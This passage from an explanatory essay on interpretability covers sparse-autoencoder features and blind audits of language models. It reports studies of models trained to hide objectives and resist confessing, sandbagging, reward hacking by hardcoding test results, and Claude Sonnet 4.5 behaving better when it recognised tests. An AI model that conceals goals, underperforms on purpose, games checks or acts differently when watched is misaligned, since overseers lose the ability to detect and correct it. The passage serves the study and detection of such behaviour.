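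Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had the stubborn habits as parts of an assistant-like character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings that character out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of these habits. They used only 1% of the full dataset, so individual examples might have more influence in longer training. But their explanation is consistent with the persona results and with the fan fiction that survived filtering.

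Removing training examples can fail to reveal a cause, just as ablating one attention head can when another takes over. If many examples teach the same habit, none of them is necessary, so the fault can remain after some are removed even though all of them contribute. Adding the suspected examples to the training data of a model that lacks the fault tests whether they are sufficient. Rosser and Lee did this for refusal, which had not increased in the model trained only on coding. When they added the top-ranked 25% of examples to its training data, refusal returned.

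The bank could run both tests, since its old forms are easy to identify. It could retrain from the general model without the old forms, then do the same again leaving out an equal number of randomly chosen forms for comparison. If only the first model stops treating the two layouts differently, the old forms caused the fault. The bank would still need a different permanent repair, because leaving out the old forms would also remove most of the model's information about that town.

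## Whether the extracted parts are the network's own

Suppose the bank's engineers find a latent that is active on old forms, ablate it, and see the wrongful declines stop. They would like to conclude that the model has an "old form" feature and that this feature causes the fault. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. Each activation is a sum of a few features.
2. A dictionary that rebuilds activations from a few latents finds those features, and not some other set of directions.
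3. The latents' names are right.
4. The network uses the features in its own computation.
5. The cause of the fault is among the parts that the dictionary extracted.

Debugging doesn't need all five. A latent that mixes two features may still be good enough for a repair, while an accurate latent with a misleading name could lead the engineers to check the wrong part of the form. So some objections matter for finding faults, while others only weaken the claim to have found the network's true parts.

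### Sparse structure in untrained networks

We can't check directly whether an activation is a sum of a few features, because we have no list of the features. The usual evidence is that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations fairly well and that many of their latents make sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how strong this evidence is in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described a sample of latents and used each description to judge which highlighted words activated the latent.

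In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This supports their hypothesis that the sparse structure comes from the text, since any one word is absent from most passages, and that a random network preserves much of it. They also consider that random networks may add sparse structure of their own.

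The latents in random networks, though, tended to be active on only one token or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks became less specific to particular tokens in later layers. A latent for something abstract, such as financial risk, is therefore some evidence of learned computation. A latent for the colon is almost none, because a random network would probably have one too. This hardly affects the bank, because its engineers want to know whether the decision depends on the colon, and they can test that with an intervention wherever the latent came from.

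### One latent for two features

Suppose a network has two features with perpendicular directions of length 1, $a$ and $b$, and they are always active together at strength 1. A dictionary could represent them with two latents, for a total strength of 2, or with a single latent along $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, at a strength of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Both rebuild $a+b$ perfectly, but the single latent has the lower L1 penalty, so training merges the features. TopK has no L1 penalty, but merging frees one of its $k$ places, which it can use to reduce the error elsewhere.

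More data of the same kind would not help, because every new activation contains the same sum. Dropping the preference for sparsity wouldn't help either, since the two dictionaries would then score equally well. The merged latent could be correct, if the network has only one feature there and the two separate features exist only in our description. To tell which is the case, a researcher needs an input on which one feature appears without the other, or an experiment on whether later layers respond differently to $a$ and $b$.

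The old layout and the depressed town are such a pair, so a dictionary trained on the bank's records may have a single latent for "old form from that town". Ablating that latent could stop the wrongful declines but might also remove useful information about the town.

Features that vary independently can also merge if the dictionary has spare latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, is sparser because only one is active at a time, but it has no latent for "blue".

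Feature absorption follows the same arithmetic when one feature implies another. For example, a latent for "elephant" can take over the direction for "begins with e". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple model with two such features, and found a clear example in Gemma-2-2B. One latent looked like a detector for tokens that begin with S, but it did not activate on "short", while a separate latent for "short" did. The second latent's direction had about a fifth of the first's overlap with a probe for initial S, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of "short". When the researchers first removed the S component from its direction, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

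They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption hinders debugging because ablating an "old form" latent leaves the absorbed cases unchanged. But once the engineers have the idea of old forms, they can label some and train a probe to detect them. They can then look for a narrower latent that activates on the forms the probe detects but the original latent misses.

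### What the theorems assume

Under some conditions there is only one sparse decomposition. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a list of $M$. They prove that no other dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with fewer active latents, or with the same $M$ and $K$. To rebuild them exactly, a dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

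The proof needs two further assumptions. The feature directions must not come close to cancelling in small groups. Formally, if $A$ is the matrix of directions, there is a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\lVert A v\rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v\rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

The triangle of three arrows satisfies this if only one feature is active at a time. It fails if two can be active, because the three arrows add up to zero.

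The other assumption, richness, requires every group of $K$ features to occur together, with strengths that vary freely. This excludes the blue squares, whose colour and shape always have equal strength. If the two strengths varied independently, a single "blue square" direction couldn't rebuild every combination. Real language models surely violate richness to some extent, since some features, such as those for two different previous words, exclude each other.

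A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. It guarantees recovery of the most common features, provided that each feature is sometimes active without each of the others, that the researcher has chosen the right sparsity, and that training comes reasonably close to the best possible loss. Peng and colleagues extend this to features that imply one another, but the guarantee then covers only when the latents are active, because the directions are no longer unique:

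$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1)$$

If feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, the two sides have latents active on the same inputs for any $\lambda \ge 0$. An engineer could therefore rely on such a latent as a detector without knowing which direction to use for steering. Absorption corresponds to $\lambda = -1$. The theorem rules it out by assuming that the narrower feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, which would make $z_1 - z_2$ negative.

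Disentanglement methods are meant to recover independent factors from mixtures that may be more complicated than sums, and their theorems need other assumptions. Two independent Gaussian factors with the same variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so no amount of data can determine the axes. Independent component analysis avoids this by assuming a linear mixture with at most one Gaussian factor. For arbitrary nonlinear mixtures, independence isn't enough to identify the factors, whatever their distributions. Theorems for this case therefore restrict the kind of mixture or add side information, such as a time or a label that changes how the factors vary, though using such a label is a mild form of supervision.

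### Tests of agreement

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built the activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, every design explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

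These recovery rates may not apply to language models, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than, say, 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. But the test shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the right features.

In a real network, researchers can instead check whether separate training runs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations from different random starting points. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's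 latents appeared in no other run. Some of these latents, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had excellent descriptions.

This is strong evidence against the idea that one dictionary lists *the* features of a network. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations. That is enough for much debugging, because a latent that appears in only one run can still help an engineer find the colon. But if one run produces no suitable latent, that is very weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

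Some of the disagreement may come from too little training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on up to 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, though reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. They also prove that a run on a random sample of the data must eventually agree with a run on all of it if the runs have the same objective and enough data, training reaches the optimum, and there is only one optimal set of features, which is the point in dispute.

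The unstable latents may also matter less than you would expect from their number. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that such latents carry little of the signal needed for reconstruction or prediction, and together span similar subspaces across runs. This would fit Bhalla and colleagues' explanation that different runs tile the same curves differently.

Dictionary size is another source of disagreement. Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in a large dictionary were combinations of simpler ones by training a second sparse autoencoder on the latent directions of one trained on GPT-2 Small. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Across all the directions, the parts explained 55% of the variance. This doesn't quite show that the Einstein latent is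 a compound, because a network with a separate feature for Einstein might still place it near "scientist" and "German", and the unexplained 45% could include what is specific to him.

Peng and colleagues found more stability when they tested their theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Some latents that mixed concepts also separated as the dictionaries grew. For example, one latent in a small dictionary responded both to mathematical transforms and to a question about Autobots, from the *Transformers* films, while the largest dictionary had a separate latent for the franchise.

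This is the best evidence so far that sparse features are more than a convenient description, although it comes from vectors for whole texts, which may behave differently from a residual stream. It is also consistent with the Einstein result, since a large dictionary can keep most of a small one's latents and add compound ones. For the bank, dictionary size is mostly a practical choice, because if "old form" splits into five latents, the engineers can ablate all five.

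### Massive activations

The latents that seem most important can be the least reproducible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents in one run typically had no match in another. In the five worst-affected models, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had no match.

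The cause is a few enormous values that transformers produce at certain tokens, often the first. These values put 70–99.9% of the variance in a single direction in the ten models tested. Suppose an activation has a component of 120 along this direction. One latent pointing the same way could rebuild it with a strength of 120. So could two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and a strength of 100 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK does not favor the single latent, so each run finds its own combination. If a researcher ablates one of the pair, the other leaves an uncancelled 80 in the second coordinate, which may do great damage even though neither latent represents anything useful there. In four models, this kind of cancellation accounted for 88–100% of the damage from ablating top latents.

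An L1 penalty does favour the single latent, because the strengths add up to 120 instead of 200. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised agreement among GPT-2's top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%. This may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose found the older L1 dictionaries more stable.

The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. If it holds 99.9% of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly, leaving a third of the remaining variance unexplained lowers the score by only 0.03 percentage points. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

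This problem harms debugging, because engineers often use ablation to choose which latents to study, but it is easy to correct. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the dictionary and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, agreement among the top 50 latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Agreement across whole dictionaries remained between 44% and 68%, so the correction fixes the ranking but does not make the dictionary unique. The bank's comparison of the same form in two layouts should be less vulnerable to this problem, since the massive values are probably similar in both versions.

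### Errors in naming

A latent can get a bad name because of the dictionary or because of the language model that describes it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four failures, and the table adds examples from the bank.

| Failure | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed syntax | Describer | It writes "loan applications" for a latent that is active on colons in forms |
| Missed context | Describer | It writes "colons" for a latent that ignores colons outside forms |
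| Incoherent splitting | Dictionary | Two latents divide the old forms between them for no clear reason |
| Noisy activation | Dictionary | A latent is active on forms, song lyrics and lists of car parts |

The distinction matters because a new description can fix a describer's mistake, but fixing a mistake in the dictionary may require retraining the dictionary. Incoherent splitting is especially easy to miss, since each of the two latents looks sensible until someone compares them. The system built by Kim and colleagues collects descriptions from three language models, scores them in three ways, and directs people to latents that need checking. Agreement between describers is only a rough guide to whether a description is right, because they may all miss the same things.

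Sometimes an extracted part has no familiar name. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method researchers understood only in retrospect. A person or model looking for everyday concepts would probably have given its units plausible but wrong names.

Names also depend on the text used to produce them, as testingthewaters argued about neurons. Ghosh and colleagues found that training a dictionary on unusually varied activations, instead of a random sample, gave better description scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. A high description score may therefore partly reflect the choice of training data.

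A name that fits a latent's top passages can also fail when a passage is reworded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether TopK latents in GPT-2 stayed active when a passage was reworded without changing its meaning. Common latents nearly always did. Rare latents, active on 0.5–5% of tokens, stayed active 64.5% of the time when 32 latents could be active at once and 49.7% when 128 could. Reconstruction improved as more latents were active, so measuring it would not reveal the problem. When more latents can be active, many have nearly equal scores around the cutoff, and a small change can make one inactive. Latents closest to the cutoff became inactive 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

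This makes it hard to choose how many latents should be active. Peng and colleagues found that allowing more active latents stopped a general latent for words beginning with "a" from splitting, but this may also make rare latents less reliable. A latent for colons should stop activating if a rewording removes the colons, so it is not always an error when a latent stops activating after a rewording.

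Naming errors can waste a lot of an engineer's time, but they needn't lead to a wrong repair. If the bank's engineers believe the description "loan applications", they may never suspect the layout. But if they guess "old form" despite the bad description, they can test the guess by retyping forms.

### Random directions that pass the tests

Successful edits are the usual evidence that a network uses the features in a dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether partly random dictionaries could do as well. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder's templates stayed fixed at random values while the directions were trained. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions were trained but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

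In the editing test, the researchers trained a mask to choose which latents to copy from one city to another. A successful edit would, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. The soft-frozen dictionary was also close on description scores (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting a concept with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72).

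These dictionaries were less random than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees and gain a component of 0.6 along a new one. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. Learning the directions does help. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was 0.57–0.62, and in a comparison using JumpReLU the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

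Still, 0.57–0.62 is high for random directions. With 73,728 latents to choose from, a trained mask can find a group that together contains the information about a city's country, even if the network uses none of those latents as a unit. Success in such a test shows only that the group contains the information. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

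An experiment on one latent, chosen in advance, is more informative. Chanin and colleagues removed only the S component from the latent for "short", and the effect of ablating the latent vanished. The bank's engineers could run the same test on "old form" and also repeat their whole search using a dictionary with random directions. If the random dictionary led to an equally good repair, the repair would still work, but its success would not be evidence that they had found a part of the model.

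### What the dictionary leaves out

Even if every premise so far holds, the fault could lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of eight sizes for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with roughly 35 to 44 latents active at a time. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The first doubling in size reduced the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07. If the improvements keep shrinking at the same average rate, the error will level off at about 0.96, so a dictionary of unlimited size would still leave about a third of the smallest one's error.

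That is an extrapolation from one model, and allowing more active latents would reduce the error further. But the remaining error is unlikely to be plain noise, because Delisle and Tan cite a finding that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of it. In their own experiments with 64 active latents, 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction remained unexplained.

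Rare features are the most likely to be missing. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary had no latent for the phrase "make sure", although the next size up did. The smallest dictionary's error was 3.29 where the larger one's "make sure" latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $1/i^{1.5}$, the recovery theorem guarantees that a dictionary of $m$ latents will recover about the $m^{1/3}$ most common features, up to a constant factor. For 65,536 latents, that is only around 40. Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations, so the guarantee is probably very pessimistic, but it doesn't cover a feature as rare as an obsolete loan form. Training the dictionary on loan applications would make that feature common.

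Gaps in coverage are a more serious problem for debugging than disagreement between runs, because the engineers could study every latent and still miss the cause. Each activation is the sum of a reconstruction and an error, so they can measure the gap by patching each part separately from an old-form run into a new-form run. Suppose the logit difference $d$ is 2 with colons and −1 with bars. If patching the reconstruction alone raises $d$ from −1 to 1.5, the latents capture most of the cause. If patching the error alone has that effect, the engineers should try another layer, or a dictionary trained on more forms like the failing ones, instead of studying these latents further.

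## What the methods find in blind audits and against simpler tools

The bank's engineers could easily confirm a latent for old forms once somebody had told them about the colons. A blind audit is a harder and fairer test. Investigators have to identify a fault that somebody else put in the model. The organisers know the answer, so they can count successes and compare investigators with different tools. Black-box tools let an investigator choose the model's input text and read its output. White-box tools also give access to the activations or weights.

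### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their faulty model secretly exploits the biases of reward models, and was later used to test natural language autoencoders. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

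*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But it is hard to credit a team's success to one tool, because people combine tools and each result changes what they try next. Four teams are also too few for a comparison, and people who already know the answer can't repeat the audit.

Language-model agents can repeat the audit as often as the researchers like. When agents later audited this model, plain search of the invented documents in its training text worked well without a sparse autoencoder. An auditor who has the training data should therefore probably search it first. Plain search had an unusual advantage in this audit, though, because the documents describe the biases in words. The bank's loan records contain the correlation between colons and default but no description of it,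 so an engineer could read a thousand of them without noticing it.

### Fifty-six models that do not confess

Testing on one faulty model can't establish which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each responds as an invented assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain situations, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

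The researchers added each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers collected prompts that drew out confessions and trained the models to resist them. One version of this training teaches the models to imitate cleaned-up replies. The other, KTO, also penalises the original confessions, and its models confess less often. Combining the two ways of adding a behaviour with the two ways of hiding it gives four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

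The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten predictions, and it succeeded if a judge model found the true behaviour among them. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

Three of the black-box tools depend on how a chat model receives its text. *Prefilling* forces the target's reply to begin with words the investigator has chosen, such as the start of a confession. *User sampling* has the target write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. A model trained to hide something when it answers as the assistant may still reveal it in these other settings. Each tool also came in a "scaffolded"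 version, in which a second language model writes many varied inputs, runs the target on them and gives the investigator all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
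| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%). On the KTO models, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with no extra tool. Activation oracles and steering towards confession performed best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

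The scaffolded tools' lead also depends heavily on the type of model. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. This makes sense because the documents were raw text, which is also what text completion prompts a model to produce. On the group that was hardest to audit, trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by 2.1 points. With 224 runs per tool in that group, that difference could easily be chance, so none of the tools, black-box or white-box, clearly helped on these models.

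The percentages are hard to apply to real audits for two reasons. The scoring allowed ten predictions, which is generous because a developer would have to investigate all ten. Every target also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would report a problem in a model that has none. The token limit also favoured some tools, because it covered only what the investigator wrote. A scaffolded tool could run a second model over many prompts without using any of the investigator's 25,000 tokens.

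### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it because they had developed the tools using a simpler test, in which a judge decided whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on that test did not always raise the agent's success rate.

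Unscaffolded text completion was useful, but agents never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When agents had prefilling, they tended to start the target's reply with words it would probably have produced anyway, so they learned nothing new. Scaffolding fixed much of this by running varied trials for the agent.

A tool can also lead an agent away from something it would have found alone. Agents with Petri's transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs their questions were about ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Agents with the transcripts were better at finding a model that defers to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, against 17 without them) but worse at finding one that puts animal welfare first (37, against 60). Honesty steering was more damaging, because steered models often admitted to bad behaviours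 they didn't have and the agents investigated these false confessions.

The agents still have difficulty getting from a clue to the right idea. One target was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder's output included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a very direct clue. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code, but never gave the model an impossible problem to see how it passed the tests. Similar failures also occur with black-box tools. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, and the agents reported this behavior as sycophancy.

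Latents can help a lot when the agent follows up the clues they give. One of the models trained on documents is sceptical of AI regulation when someone mentions specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8. It succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 runs) and with scaffolded prefilling and text completion (15 each). No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

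The benchmark doesn't settle how useful sparse autoencoders could be in an audit, because it used them in a fairly weak way. The tool ran the target on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active latents at each token in one layer, after discarding positions where the latents had no common theme. Generic prompts may not reveal a behaviour that appears only in particular situations. The tool also didn't compare the target with the original Llama, although such comparisons produced both the toxic persona latent and the readable traces of narrow fine-tuning. It used only one dictionary, a public release from Goodfire. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when the study appeared, and a better one might have been able to use a latent about programming contests. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

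Since scaffolding worked, the bank could try something similar. A language model could rewrite each declined form in fifty ways, changing the name, income, field order and punctuation, and record which changes turn a decline into an approval. That would find the colons without anyone examining the network's internals, as long as the model varied the punctuation. Finding them through a latent doesn't require anyone to vary the punctuation, which is the main argument for looking inside the network.

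Black-box search isn't always enough either. In an audit by Taylor and colleagues, some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Neither chatting with the models nor simple white-box methods reliably distinguished the sandbaggers from models that were simply weak. Further training was more effective because it restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it also improved honest models, which could make them look like sandbaggers.

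### Detecting and steering known concepts

Audits take a lot of resources, so most comparisons with simpler tools use narrower tasks. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can make a model write about that concept. According to Peng and colleagues' position paper on discovery, Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts, then compared a latent from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with other detectors. Four of the other detectors did better than the latent, including an ordinary classifier on the raw activations and a language model that was asked whether the concept was present.

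The steering test increased the strength of the latent that best predicted the concept while the model answered an unrelated question. A judge scored whether the answer was fluent, addressed the question, and included the concept. An instruction in the prompt and fine-tuning on examples both worked better than steering with the latent. The prompt's advantage isn't very surprising, because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy one.

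Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token and another on the latents computed from that activation. The classifier trained on latents did no better, including when one answer was much rarer than the other, when there were few labelled examples, and when some labels were wrong.

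Peng and colleagues attribute this to the information that a dictionary discards. Suppose a latent for young applicants stays at zero until the match with its template reaches 1, and a form that mentions a first job gives a match of 0.6. The latent is then 0, as it would be for a pensioner, while a probe on the raw activation can still use the 0.6. This argument is correct, but it was still reasonable to hope that a classifier with only twenty labelled examples would gain more from tidy inputs than it lost in information. The tests with scarce and noisy labels are therefore the most informative part of the study.

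Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly expected a classifier using a few understandable latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data than one using raw activations, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental cues. Nanda and colleagues report that this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. In 2025 the team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* and reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

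That failed prediction matters to the bank because the bank's classifier relies on an accidental cue. But the prediction was about latents chosen automatically. SHIFT used latents to remove such a cue, but a person had to judge which ones to switch off.

These results are good evidence against using a sparse autoencoder as a detector or a steering tool when labels or a prompt would be enough. They may not hold for every way of choosing latents. Peng and colleagues mention more recent studies in which steering with latents performs closer to the alternatives. One of these, by Arad and colleagues, attributes the earlier failures to choosing the wrong latents.

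### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

The same pattern appeared when Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Nanda and colleagues, writing from outside Anthropic, explain that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested and then chose the most ethical action, so the tests were measuring this recognition as much as alignment.

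Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations and repeated the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The team got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, by subtracting the activations on one from those on the other. Latents from sparse autoencoders did not work better, although researchers built sparse autoencoders partly because they hoped to get cleaner directions than such quick methods give.

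The true rate of bad behaviour when nobody is testing the model could be higher than 8%, because the steering removed only part of its awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because a large enough change to the activations may cause bad behaviour by itself. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such experiments.

Still, better test prompts could not easily have achieved the same result, because it is hard to write a test that a capable model won't recognise. The experiment shows that working with activations can make a practical difference without a dictionary or much understanding of the mechanism. It provides little evidence about unsupervised search, since the researchers already knew what they wanted to suppress.

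### Does the case for discovery survive the audits?

Peng and colleagues answer the negative results with their distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Their main example of discovery is a method by Movva and colleagues for generating hypotheses from text. Given thousands of news headlines and the attention each received, the method computes latents for every headline, selects the latents that predict attention, and has a language model describe them. Its hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

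Other examples come closer to debugging. Movva and colleagues applied a similar method to the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, and found that people in some datasets tended to prefer toxic responses and to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Tjuatja and Neubig compared two sizes of the OLMo 2 model and found that the larger one was better at archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", which probably no one would have thought to test for in advance.

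Movva is also one of the two lead authors on the position paper, so the main positive result comes partly from the people making the argument. A bigger problem is that a blind audit is a discovery task, and sparse autoencoders did poorly in the largest set of audits. If the distinction between known and unknown concepts explained when sparse autoencoders work, they should have been among the best tools in those audits.

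The successful cases, unlike the audits, offered a way to tell which latents mattered. Every headline came with a number, and the method could discard any latent that did not predict it. The comparison of two OLMo models had two sets of outputs to tell apart. An auditor with no specific problem to investigate has nothing to rank latents by, and gets a long list of whatever is active. Peng and colleagues write that choosing the relevant concepts is straightforward once the dictionary has listed them. That seems right when there is an outcome to predict, but it was clearly wrong for the agents that saw a latent for programming contests and asked about puzzles.

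So whether latents are useful may depend on what is already known. If the concept is known, a probe or a prompt is usually better. If only a symptom is known, latents can narrow the search a great deal. If neither is known, there is little evidence that latents beat a language model that tries many varied prompts. The bank is in the second case, because it has suspicious declines to rank its latents by.

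This reading is a hypothesis formed after the results were known, but a fairly simple experiment could test it. Researchers could repeat the audits on the same 56 models and give the agent one unexplained example of the bad behaviour, along with a normal response to a similar prompt. If latents help much more than they did with generic prompts, the problem was that the agent had no symptom to start from. Agents using the scaffolded black-box tools should get the same example, because it would probably help them too.

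### Probes for reward hacking

Once a concept has a name, practical work tends to move to supervised tools, such as Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by copying a known solution or exploiting a bug in the grader. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire examined three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. This count includes reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently, so it covers much more than dramatic cheating.

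To build the monitor, they wrote simple synthetic coding examples with and without the behaviour and subtracted the average activations:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{hack}} - \bar h_{\text{honest}}$$

A new activation $h$ then gets the score $w \cdot h$. This takes one multiplication per coordinate on activations that the model has already computed, which is far less computation than a second language model would need to read every transcript. Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases missed by language models that monitor the written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond the kind of data used to build them.

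People had been describing reward hacking for years, and the researchers could write examples of it from the start, so they did not discover the concept with an unsupervised method. But they borrowed a technique from unsupervised work to check what they had found. They looked for the internet text with the highest scores and found a passage about computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another about a network that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither resembles the synthetic code, which is good evidence that the direction represents something more general than a quirk of those examples.

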